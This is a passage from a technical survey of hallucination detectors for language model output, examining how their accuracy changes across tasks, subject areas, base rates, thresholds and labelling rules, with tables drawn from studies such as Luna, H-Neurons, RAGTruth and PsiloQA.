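| Mathematics | MIND 0.84 | MIND 0.79 | Self-evaluation 0.77 | LN-Entropy 0.83 |
| Science problems | PRISM 0.81 | MIND 0.81 | MIND 0.79 | MIND 0.81 |
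| Code | EigenScore 0.72 | Self-evaluation 0.77 | Self-evaluation 0.65 | SEP 0.69 |
| Calls to software tools | SAPLMA 0.93 | MIND 0.88 | SAPLMA 0.90 | SAPLMA 0.88 |
| Multilingual questions | SelfCheck-BERT 0.74 | SAR 0.80 | MIND 0.72 | MIND 0.75 |

Detectors trained on activations came first in 24 of the 32 combinations, and MIND alone in 13. This family of methods led fairly consistently, but the best method within it varied. PRISM, for example, was best on four of the eight tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and on none for Qwen3-8B. The main exception to the family's lead was code, where MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA did not come first for any generator and MIND scored between 0.54 and 0.66.

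Some tasks were also much harder than others. SAPLMA scored 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls and 0.67 on its summaries, with new training data in both cases. No detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries for any of the four generators. So when a detector trained elsewhere scores about 0.65 on summaries, as some of the observer probes did on HaluEval, the task itself may explain some of the shortfall.

Small differences in the table mean little, partly because some of the test sets appear to be tiny. All the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, are rounded multiples of 1/128, as you would expect if the test set had only 64 or 128 pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer, which roughly 20 answers would give. On that dataset SAPLMA scored 0.95 and MIND 0.58, even though MIND did better than SAPLMA on several other datasets.

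The benchmark's near-random scores may also be inflated. No AUROC for an individual dataset is below 0.50, although many detectors score close to that and some should fall below it by chance. The researchers probably reversed a detector's scores wherever that improved the result. This requires the new dataset's labels, which someone moving a detector to an unlabelled task would not have. Reversing ReDeEP's scores on restaurant descriptions would turn its AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60.

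## From one subject matter to another

When a company uses one generator to answer questions from its contracts, accounts and support manuals, the task stays the same but several other things change for the detector. Vocabulary differs, so a detector trained on news has to recognize that "afebrile" in a doctor's notes agrees with "no fever" in the generator's answer. The evidence may also take another form, such as a cell in a table, an exception later in a statute, or a function in a different file. Some claims need a different kind of reasoning, such as working out that revenue rose by 12% when the accounts only list 250 in one column and 280 in the next. A generator has also learned more about some subjects than others, so it makes different mistakes in each. This difference matters most for probes on answers written without a source.

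Experiments on several subjects suggest that detectors cope fairly well with new vocabulary and much worse with unfamiliar kinds of evidence.

### Legal, medical and financial text

The best-documented test of a text classifier is in *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Galileo, a company that sells evaluation software. The researchers took questions and documents on five subjects from existing datasets and had GPT-3.5 and Claude-3-Haiku answer the questions from the documents. GPT-4-turbo then labelled each sentence of the answers as supported or unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train their detector, also called Luna, starting from an entailment model with 440 million parameters. They trained one version on all five subjects and another on only some of the general-knowledge and biomedical data. The table gives the AUROC of both versions, and of ChainPoll,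 an ensemble of prompted GPT-3.5 judgements, on the three subjects that the second version was not trained on.

| Subject | Test answers | Share hallucinated | Luna, all five subjects | Luna, general and biomedical only | ChainPoll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 600 | 22% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Law | 500 | 6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 5,000 | 5% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

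The second version did about as well as the first on customer support and law. The legal result is less certain because the test set has only about 30 hallucinated answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way. The first version also had only 1,500 legal training examples, so training it on more legal text might have given the second version a higher score to match. On finance, the second version's loss of 0.18 is far too large to be chance, and it left Luna well behind ChainPoll.

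The financial questions come from FinQA and TAT-QA, which require calculations with figures from tables, whereas the other subjects rely mostly on prose. Luna may have lacked practice with tables and arithmetic rather than with financial terms. We can't tell from this experiment, because it has no test set of financial prose. GPT-4-turbo's labels may also have widened the gap. If GPT-4-turbo made consistent mistakes when checking sums, only the version of Luna trained on financial examples could have learned them.

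Checking figures is hard even for a detector made for finance. *FinGround* (2026), a system for verifying claims about US financial filings, caught only 71.4% of hallucinated values that were within 5% of the true figure.

Financial test data can also contain shortcuts. PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about US company filings, pairs each sound answer with a hallucinated one. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) analysed 15,443 pairs and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the sound ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the sound ones have at most 55. A rule that flags every answer longer than 55 words would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 75% without using the filings. A detector trained on PHANTOM could learn that rule and then fail on a generator that writes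 long, accurate answers. According to *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), Herlihy and Rudinger found in 2021 that clinical entailment datasets also contain annotation artifacts that can inflate a model's score.

There is less evidence from medicine. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared automatic scores with human labels on summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. Metrics with no exposure to clinical text correlated well with the human labels, but they relied too heavily on how much of a summary was copied word for word from the notes. Utama and colleagues found the same shortcut on news summaries, so the change of subject did not cause it. A thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), notes that hospital and news summarization also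 differ in the length of the source and the summary, so medical vocabulary may not be the cause of a lower score.

*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) reports that QAFactEval, QuestEval and SummaC, all developed on news, performed poorly on summaries in specialist fields. But the summaries of medical articles from PubMed contained so few errors that the detectors' scores on them are unreliable.

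### From mathematics to finance and code

FinQA also appears in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, in which Min, Pang and colleagues trained a detector on mathematics alone. They had GPT-4o-mini solve mathematics problems and asked four other models to mark the mistakes in its solutions. They combined the marks into a score for each token, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a stronger judge. They then trained versions of Qwen3 on about 49,000 solutions. Here a hallucination is a false step or result, and there is no source text.

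The researchers tested the detectors on physics problems, graduate-level science questions and FinQA, none of which they had used in training. On all three, the detectors were much better at finding errors than Qwen3 was before training, and better than GPT-4.1. FinQA is one of the two datasets behind Luna's worst result, so a detector doing well on it without any financial training examples supports the view that Luna lacked practice with calculation. But the two studies differ in other ways. The largest mathematics detector has 8 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as Luna, and the researchers scored it on how precisely it located errors in wrong answers, not on separating wrong answers from right ones.

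Code was harder. The table gives the F1, in per cent, for finding the wrong tokens in faulty solutions to one set of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems. The first version of the detector was trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics solutions. The second was also trained on Gemini-2.0-Flash's mathematics solutions and on programs by both models.

| Generator of the test solutions | Training data | Mathematics | Code-Elo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
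|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | mathematics only | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | mathematics and code | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | mathematics only | 41.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | mathematics and code | 42.5 | 68.2 | 56.8 |

On GPT-4o-mini's programs, the mathematics detector scored 24 to 29 points lower than a detector trained on both mathematics and code. The detector trained on both did better on code than on mathematics, so errors in code are not inherently hard to find. The detector also scored low on Gemini's mathematics, but adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the score by only one point. The low score there probably comes from harder errors or noisier labels rather than an unfamiliar generator.

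Part of the loss on code may come from a threshold poorly suited to code. The researchers kept it at 0.5, and the mathematics detector passed about 99% of the tokens in GPT-4o-mini's sound programs, compared with about 94% to 95% after training on code. Because the mathematics detector flagged tokens less readily, a lower threshold might have caught more errors. The researchers report AUROC for mathematics but not for code, so the size of this effect is unknown.

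They also tried to remedy this by training separate detectors for mathematics and code and averaging their weights. The merged detector reached 68.0% on Code-Elo, but its score on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics fell from 64.6% to 48.8%.

### Code and tool output as evidence

A programming problem of this kind has no source text, but a coding assistant usually works from a user's request and an existing repository, so a detector has to check its answer against both. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this case in *Beyond Document Grounding*. They started with real fixes for reported bugs in open-source projects, then had the language model Gemma 4 31B change small parts of some of the fixes. In one example, the program calls a nonexistent function, "set_active_device", and only that name counts as hallucinated. Other changes introduce a wrong value or condition, or behaviour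 the user didn't ask for.

A correct fix may call functions that are missing from the files shown to the detector, which would make those functions look invented. The researchers therefore added the functions' definitions to the evidence, taking them from the project as it stood before the fix. They also used separate projects for training and testing.

The test set has 2,015 answers, about half with planted errors. LettuceDetect-large, the classifier trained on RAGTruth, reached only 0.17 on span F1, which measures how well the flagged characters match the wrong ones. It found 37% of the wrong characters, and only 11% of the characters it flagged were wrong. A new detector with 2 billion parameters, trained on the benchmark's data, reached 0.60. It is much larger than LettuceDetect and has a different design, but a smaller classifier of LettuceDetect's type reached 0.51 after training on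 the same data, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training data.

Detectors that give one verdict per answer did no better. MiniCheck-7B flagged every answer, and about half the answers that HHEM-2.1-Open, Lynx-8B and Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B flagged were sound, which is what flagging at random would produce. The researchers traced many of these false alarms to correct new code. A detail missing from the source is usually an error in a summary, but the new lines in a bug fix are always missing from the old files, and they are correct if they do what the user asked. A detector trained on documents applies a rule that doesn't hold for code, so moving its threshold would not help much.

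The benchmark also covers developer tool output, such as test results and search listings, and three kinds of formatted document. The table gives the span F1 of the two new detectors and of GPT-OSS-120B, which used a general prompt and was not trained on the data.

| Source | New detector, 2 billion parameters | New small classifier | GPT-OSS-120B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
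| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Research papers on language processing | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Software project descriptions | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

GPT-OSS-120B did almost as well on research papers as on Wikipedia, although the papers are full of technical terms. Its score halved on tool output and fell further on code. A prompt written for code raised the code score only to 0.21. This again suggests that specialist vocabulary hurts detection less than a change in the form of the evidence does.

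Kovács and colleagues ran LettuceDetect-large only on code. Without its score on the planted errors in Wikipedia text, it's unclear how much of its failure comes from the subject and how much from the way the errors were made. The 0.60 also doesn't show how the new detector would do on mistakes that coding assistants make themselves, since its training and test errors come from the same procedure. The researchers acknowledge that most of their labels are synthetic, but they reviewed all the code test examples with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

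### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Probes can work without the evidence as input, so the form of a source affects them less. A change of subject could still affect a probe if a model's internal signs of error differ between, say, law and science. The clearest claim that these signs differ comes from a study of "hallucination neurons".

Each neuron in a language model's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by the neuron's activation a, to the model's internal state. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured each neuron's contribution to an answer as the size of this product relative to the layer's whole output. They then trained a logistic regression on these contributions to predict whether the answer was wrong. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the regression's weights pushed most of them to exactly zero, leaving fewer than 0.1% of the neurons.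 Those that push the prediction towards "wrong" are the hallucination neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on trivia questions and tested them on biomedical ones, using six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 78.8% on trivia and 71.4% on biomedical questions. Detectors using the same number of randomly chosen neurons averaged 58.3% on the biomedical questions. On NQ-Open, a second set of general questions, average accuracy was 68.8%. Accuracy therefore fell no more on a new subject than on another general dataset.

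Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, a preprint, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Nemotron-Mini-4B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions in each of six domains. For every neuron j, they computed

c_j = a_j · ‖w_j‖,

which, unlike the earlier measure, does not divide by the layer's output. They then trained a classifier with the same kind of penalty for each domain and tested it on all six. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

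| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

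The average score is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The classifiers for code barely worked even on code, but the gap is about the same without that domain, with averages of 0.82 and 0.59. Scores dropped across domains for all five models, by between 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini.

In the individual models, 42 of the 150 transfers scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The lowest score was 0.210, for Nemotron's code classifier on moral questions. Some test sets are very small. Llama-3.1-8B's moral test set has only 26 answers, and on it the classifier trained on general questions scored 0.876, higher than the one trained on moral questions. But Phi-3.5-mini's law classifier scored 0.256 on 192 answers to moral questions, and chance can't explain a score that low on that many answers.

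Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations for the loss. Models may store knowledge of different subjects in different neurons, so retrieval failures show up in different places. Different subjects may need different reasoning, which can go wrong in different neurons. Or how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy may vary by subject, and the classifiers may pick up that mismatch. They favour the first two, arguing that scores below 0.5 suggest conflicting pathways, but concede that they can't decide between the three from their data.

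Their experiment also changes the task along with the subject. The general questions take free-form answers. The legal questions are multiple choice with five options, and the science questions are multiple choice with four. In the financial set, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in the moral and code sets it gives one of two verdicts. Legal and science, the pair with the best transfer in both directions, are the only two multiple-choice sets. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute that transfer to structured reasoning, which both subjects need, but the shared format is a simpler possible explanation.

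Answer formats might also explain the scores below 0.5. Suppose a model's mistakes on code are mostly a wrong "yes", and its mistakes on moral questions mostly a wrong "no". A classifier that has learned to flag "yes" on code would then rank the moral answers backwards. Whether the ranking reverses also varies between models, which is hard to explain by subject. From law to morals, the AUROC is 0.256 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.779 for Nemotron. Vaddi and Vaddi did not test for this kind of shortcut, which resembles the task shortcut in RAGTruth.

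*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) kept the format the same across three sets of open questions, on trivia, biomedicine (BioASQ) and general topics that people had searched for on the web (NQ-Open). Gemma 3 4B answered each question ten times, and the study kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The table gives AUROC, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

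| Trained on | Trivia | Biomedicine | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 (71%) | 0.87 (78%) | 0.72 (65%) |
| Biomedicine | 0.63 (50%) | 0.97 (91%) | 0.65 (50%) |
| Web questions | 0.68 (62%) | 0.81 (54%) | 0.70 (68%) |

The average loss of AUROC is 0.10, less than half of what Vaddi and Vaddi found in a model of similar size. The difference should not be attributed entirely to format, because dropping the questions with mixed results makes detection easier and the transfer test covers only one model. The direction of transfer also matters here. The trivia probe did better on biomedical questions than on trivia, while the biomedical probe, the best of the three on its own subject, lost the most on other subjects. It may have learned something specific to the questions it was trained on.

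Cavus and colleagues also found that probes using different neurons do not necessarily rely on different mechanisms. The probes for biomedicine and web questions had no neurons in common, yet the web probe reached 0.81 on biomedicine. Many neurons carry nearly the same information, and the penalty selects one of them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that were left out. Vaddi and Vaddi also saw the selection vary when they retrained on the same data with different random seeds. On average, two selections shared about 47% of the neurons that appeared in either.

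A probe's decision threshold can also be unsuitable for a new subject, even when the probe still ranks answers well. The web probe ranked biomedical answers as well as the trivia probe ranked trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 in both cases. But the table shows that its balanced accuracy on biomedicine was only 54%, against 71% for the trivia probe on trivia, mostly because its threshold did not suit biomedical answers.

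## Thresholds, base rates and labelling rules that differ between datasets

The probe trained on web questions still ranked biomedical answers well, but classifying them with its old threshold was little better than guessing. The same can happen to any detector if its scores run higher or lower on new data, or if hallucinations are much more or less common than in the training data. A different labelling rule can lower even the AUROC, even though the detector's scores stay the same.

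### One threshold for two kinds of summary

On AggreFact, Tang and colleagues tested detectors that score how consistent a summary is with its article and pass the summary if its score is above a threshold. Every detector needed a higher average threshold on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum, for all three groups of summarizers.

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how closely the summaries copy their articles. Sound CNN/Daily Mail summaries score high because their wording is largely copied, and even a small departure from the article's wording may be an error. XSum's compressed sentences have less direct support in the article even when they are correct, so detectors score both sound and faulty summaries lower.

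Suppose a detector gives sound CNN/Daily Mail summaries a score of 0.9 and faulty ones 0.7, and gives sound XSum summaries 0.5 and faulty ones 0.3. It ranks every sound summary above every faulty one within each dataset, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 0.8 classifies every CNN/Daily Mail summary correctly but flags every XSum summary, while a threshold of 0.4 classifies every XSum summary correctly but passes every CNN/Daily Mail summary. The detector's AUROC on the two datasets together is only 0.75, because faulty CNN/Daily Mail summaries score higher than sound XSum ones. Pooling lowers the AUROC here, whereas it made ReDeEP look better than it was on RAGTruth's separate tasks.

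The loss of accuracy was smaller in AggreFact. When Tang and colleagues used one threshold per detector instead of one per collection, four of the five detectors lost two to three points of balanced accuracy on the newest XSum summaries, and SummaC-ZS barely changed.

A badly placed threshold can do much more harm when hallucinations are common in one dataset and rare in another. In the preprint *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) had four small language models answer 50 questions from each of three question sets. They got 2.5% of the answers wrong on ARC-Challenge, 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. For six detection methods, most of which need no training, Cherif chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on one set and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1. The last row gives the F1 from flagging every answer, calculated from the error rate r as 2r / (1 + r), because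 precision is then r and recall is 1.

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The F1 was 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, but flagging every answer would do about as well or better on both datasets. The scores mostly reflect how many answers were wrong, as Cherif also concludes. One of the six methods, which compares several sampled answers, ranked the ARC-Challenge answers with an AUROC of 0.93. That figure is uncertain because only five of the 200 answers were wrong, but it suggests that a method with a low F1 may still rank answers well.

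### Correcting for a new base rate

If a detector is calibrated, its scores can be read as probabilities: of the examples that score 0.10, 10% are hallucinated. When the base rate changes, the same score stands for a different probability, and Bayes' theorem gives the new one. For an example with score s in a dataset where a share r of the examples is hallucinated, the odds of a hallucination are

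P(hallucinated | s) / P(sound | s) = [p(s | hallucinated) / p(s | sound)] × r / (1 − r).

The factor in square brackets compares how often hallucinated and sound examples receive this score. If it is the same in the old and new data, only the last factor changes. Writing logit(r) for ln(r / (1 − r)), taking logarithms and subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(target rate) − logit(training rate).

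Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published this kind of correction in 2002, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives it for any number of classes.

Annotators marked 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth as hallucinated, compared with 53% in the English part of PsiloQA. When a detector calibrated on RAGTruth is moved to PsiloQA, this difference adds 2.94 to the correct log-odds for every word, which multiplies the odds by about 19. A word that scores 0.10, which the detector would have passed on RAGTruth, has its odds of being hallucinated raised from 0.11 to 2.11, a probability of 0.68.

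The correction adds the same constant to every log-odds, so it moves the threshold but leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores is the same as 0.05 on the old ones, so a user who kept 0.5 on the old scores would miss many hallucinations. In the opposite direction, from PsiloQA to RAGTruth, the correction lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.32, and a user who kept the old threshold would get many false alarms.

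The calculation assumes that the detector was already calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that an error in the log-odds keeps its size after the correction, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. In the example, a detector that gives a word 0.10 when the true probability is 0.05 is off by 5 points. The correction changes these values to 0.68 and 0.50, an error of 18 points. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration, either. Cherif measured the average gap between scores and actual error rates. It was 0.08 for semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of only 0.53, and 0.37 for the comparison of sampled answers, which had an AUROC of 0.64. A detector that scored every answer at the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank answers.

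The user also has to know the new rate, and the examples within each class, hallucinated or sound, must look the same in both datasets. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, calls this a prior probability shift, in which p(y) changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. If the new data also contain a different kind of error, the factor in square brackets changes and the formula gives the wrong answer.

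Weighting words differently in training can also change the effective base rate. Hallucinated words are rare in RAGTruth, so Itkin weighted each one about 17 times as heavily as a sound word, to match the ratio of sound to hallucinated words. This raises the odds in the detector's scores about 17-fold, roughly to what they would be if half of all words were hallucinated, so the training rate in the formula should be 50%. When this detector moves to PsiloQA, the formula multiplies the odds by 1.13 instead of 19, and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.11.

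The weighting also matters on RAGTruth itself. At a threshold of 0.5, one version of Itkin's detector had a precision of 15.8% and a recall of 65.4%, so it flagged about four words for every word that was actually hallucinated. If its scores are calibrated apart from the effect of the weighting, a word is more likely than not to be hallucinated only if it scores above about 0.94.

### Moving between RAGTruth and PsiloQA

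PsiloQA has a high base rate because of how Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built it in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 language models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marked the words that disagreed. A filter then removed refusals and subjective or incomplete questions. Asking models for facts they may not know produces many errors, and removing refusals takes out answers that would mostly have counted as error-free. About 14,000 of the dataset's answers contain no marked error, and about 50,000 contain exactly one.

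Itkin trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on the other. The table shows results for the recurrent network and for a logistic regression that uses the same 33 features to score each word separately. The last column again shows the F1 from flagging everything, calculated from the base rate.

| Trained on | Tested on | Detector | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 | F1 if every word is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
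| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | Logistic regression | 0.730 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | Recurrent network | 0.840 | 0.257 | 0.11 |
| PsiloQA | RAGTruth | Logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.161 | 0.11 |
| PsiloQA | RAGTruth | Recurrent network | 0.744 | 0.185 | 0.11 |
| RAGTruth | PsiloQA | Logistic regression | 0.618 | 0.712 | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth | PsiloQA | Recurrent network | 0.634 | 0.709 | 0.69 |

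Transfer to PsiloQA has a much higher F1 than transfer to RAGTruth but a lower AUROC, and its F1 of about 0.71 is hardly better than flagging every word would give. Itkin warns that the F1 scores of the two directions are not comparable for this reason. The two measures can disagree even on one test set. On RAGTruth, logistic regression trained on PsiloQA had a lower AUROC but a higher F1 than logistic regression trained on RAGTruth, presumably because 0.5 happened to be a better threshold for its scores.

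The recurrent network also lost ranking ability, falling from 0.840 to 0.744 on RAGTruth, and a new threshold cannot recover that loss. Its lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.110 to 0.052, and was only 0.016 in the other direction. One possible reason is that the network learns how errors continue from one word to the next. In RAGTruth, a word is hallucinated 90% of the time if the previous word was, and only 0.6% of the time otherwise. Errors must begin far more often in text where half the words are wrong, so the sequence patterns the network learned may not apply there. A base-rate correction applied word by word would not fix this.

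Itkin attributes the better transfer from PsiloQA to annotation density, and advises detector builders to prioritize label quality over quantity. Itkin says PsiloQA's 4,250 training answers contain about three times as many hallucinated words as RAGTruth's 12,826 responses, which is hard to reconcile with other published figures. RAGTruth's responses average about 130 words, so together they should contain about 93,000 hallucinated words. For PsiloQA to have three times that number, each answer would need about 66, but Rykov and colleagues report that most answers have a single marked span and most spans are shorter than five words. PsiloQA has a higher share of hallucinated words than RAGTruth, but probably not a larger number.

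The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of density, because the datasets also differ in their generators, their tasks and the people or models that labelled them. Itkin gives no score for a detector trained and tested on PsiloQA, so the 0.634 may mean that RAGTruth is poor training data or that PsiloQA's errors are hard to find with these 33 features. A direct test would be to remove some of the hallucinated examples from one dataset and keep everything else the same.

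### The same text with a different label

Changing the threshold or base rate does not help when two datasets define hallucination differently. Of the 100 AggreFact summaries with opposite labels in two collections, 98 were in XSumFaith and FRANK, and two were in FRANK and SummEval. The text of each pair is identical, so no detector can match both labels. At most about 1,000 summaries could be in both XSumFaith and FRANK, so their labels conflict on roughly 10% or more of the summaries they share.

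Three trained annotators marked the spans that contained errors in XSumFaith, while three crowd workers judged each sentence in FRANK. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for XSumFaith and 0.53 for FRANK. The two datasets also gave very different proportions of error types for the same summaries, though Tang and colleagues attributed some of the difference to the difficulty of fitting FRANK's categories into their own.

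Many disagreements concern true statements that the source omits or contradicts. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless would pass a fact-checker, but it is a hallucination under FaithBench's definition.

FaithBench's "questionable" and "benign" labels make it possible to measure the effect of such choices. Agreement among the annotators was 0.75 on summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when the categories were unwanted, questionable, and a class combining consistent and benign. The labelling rule also affects a generator's apparent hallucination rate. The table gives the percentage of summaries that count as hallucinated under three rules.

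| Generator | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet ranks fourth of ten generators under the narrowest rule and joint seventh under the widest, because it often adds benign details. A detector that applied the widest rule perfectly would catch every Claude-3.5-Sonnet summary that the narrowest rule counts as hallucinated. But it would also flag about two-thirds of those the narrowest rule counts as sound (34.4% of all the model's summaries, out of 50.8%), so its balanced accuracy under that rule would be only 66%. The effect would probably be smaller on summaries that were not selected for difficulty.

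FaithBench counts benign additions as sound when scoring detectors, but RAGTruth counts them as hallucinations. Niu and colleagues chose RAGTruth's stricter rule because language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and because retrieval-based applications usually tell the generator to stay within the sources. They also tagged spans that might be true and, separately, cases where a response treated an empty field as a "no". A user who wants a more lenient rule can drop the tagged spans and rescore a detector without relabelling the data.

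### Differences in provenance, error type and unit

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. They sort benchmarks by provenance (how the errors came about), the types of error the labels distinguish, and granularity (the unit of text that receives a label).

In their 2025 paper, Rykov and colleagues listed PsiloQA's answers as natural because nobody had inserted the errors. Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on that paper, now call the dataset semi-natural and warn against treating such data as an unbiased sample of a task. PsiloQA's 53% base rate results from its design, so correcting a detector's scores for ordinary question answering requires a base rate from ordinary question answering.

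When a dataset reduces error types to a yes-or-no label, a contradiction and an unsupported addition count as the same error. In RAGTruth, additions are much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering. A detector's score can change on a dataset with a different mix, as it did when generators differed in their mix of repeated and varying mistakes. Merging categories from different datasets does not fully solve this, because the categories overlap but do not match one to one.

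The choice of unit changes both the base rate and the score. In RAGTruth, 5.6% of words are hallucinated but 43% of responses contain at least one hallucination, so a base-rate correction has to use the rate for the unit the detector scores. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or whole sentences, and on the measure used with each. They also scored each human annotator's spans in the Mu-SHROOM dataset against the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.65 by characters but 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly, so a detector with an exact-match F1 of 0.29 may be doing as well as a careful person.

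When a detector judges a whole response from its word scores, a change in response length can also make an old threshold unsuitable. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of non-hallucinated words, independently of one another, and flags a response if it flags any word in it. It would flag 18% of hallucination-free 20-word answers and 73% of 130-word ones. False alarms tend to cluster in real text, so the actual difference is probably smaller, but a threshold chosen on short answers will still flag too many long ones.

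### Finding out why a score fell

These causes call for different repairs, and a few hundred labelled examples from the new data are often enough to tell them apart.

1. Label a random sample of the new data by the rule that will apply in use. Compute the AUROC from the detector's graded scores, separately for each task and generator, and compare it with the detector's AUROC on held-out data from its training source. With 100 hallucinated and 100 sound examples, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a smaller difference means little. If only 5% of responses are hallucinated, a random sample needs about 2,000 responses to include 100 hallucinated ones.

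2. If the AUROC has held up but the balanced accuracy has fallen, the threshold is the problem. Try the base-rate correction first, with the rate in the sample as the target and, if training reweighted the classes, the effective rate as the training rate. If that does not restore the balanced accuracy, the scores have shifted for another reason, such as summaries that copy less from their source. Choose a new threshold on half of the sample and check it on the other half.

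3. If the AUROC has fallen, have someone label the sample again by the rule of the training data, without seeing the detector's scores. This person should go through the whole sample. Checking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree can only move labels in the detector's favour. If the AUROC recovers under the old rule, the detector is still applying the rule it learned, and the user has to choose between relabelling the training data and accepting that rule.

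4. If the AUROC is low under both rules, the detector has lost ranking ability or the new data are harder for any detector. A second detector trained on labelled examples from the new data can show which. If it does much better on examples it has not seen, new training is worth the cost, and if it does no better, the detector may need different inputs, such as evidence that it does not yet receive.

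## Training on more realistic and more varied errors

A detector that can no longer rank examples needs new training data. The most direct kind is human labels on natural errors, and 2,000 of them improved detection on XSum more than tens of thousands of manufactured errors did. Because these labels are slow to collect, researchers have looked for data that is quicker to produce but still resembles the text a detector will be used on. Some use a large language model to label other models' mistakes, some use one to write difficult examples, and some combine errors from several generators.

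### Labelling the mistakes that summarizers make

FactCC and Falsesum insert errors into correct sentences. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) instead collected errors that summarization models had made on their own. They trained the language model T5 in five sizes, from T5-small to T5-11B, on XSum and had all five summarize the same CNN/Daily Mail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This produced about 1.4 million examples.

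Using summarizers of different sizes gives a range of errors, but the two smallest models produced about 65% of all the inconsistent examples. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of T5-small's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of T5-11B's.

FLAN-PaLM's labels are mostly accurate, but less so for the summaries it labelled consistent. Ten researchers checked 100 examples and agreed with 89 of the labels. They agreed with 49 of the 50 "inconsistent" labels but only 40 of the 50 "consistent" ones, so about one in five training examples labelled consistent contains an error. Filtering the data made the labels more accurate but did not improve the detector.

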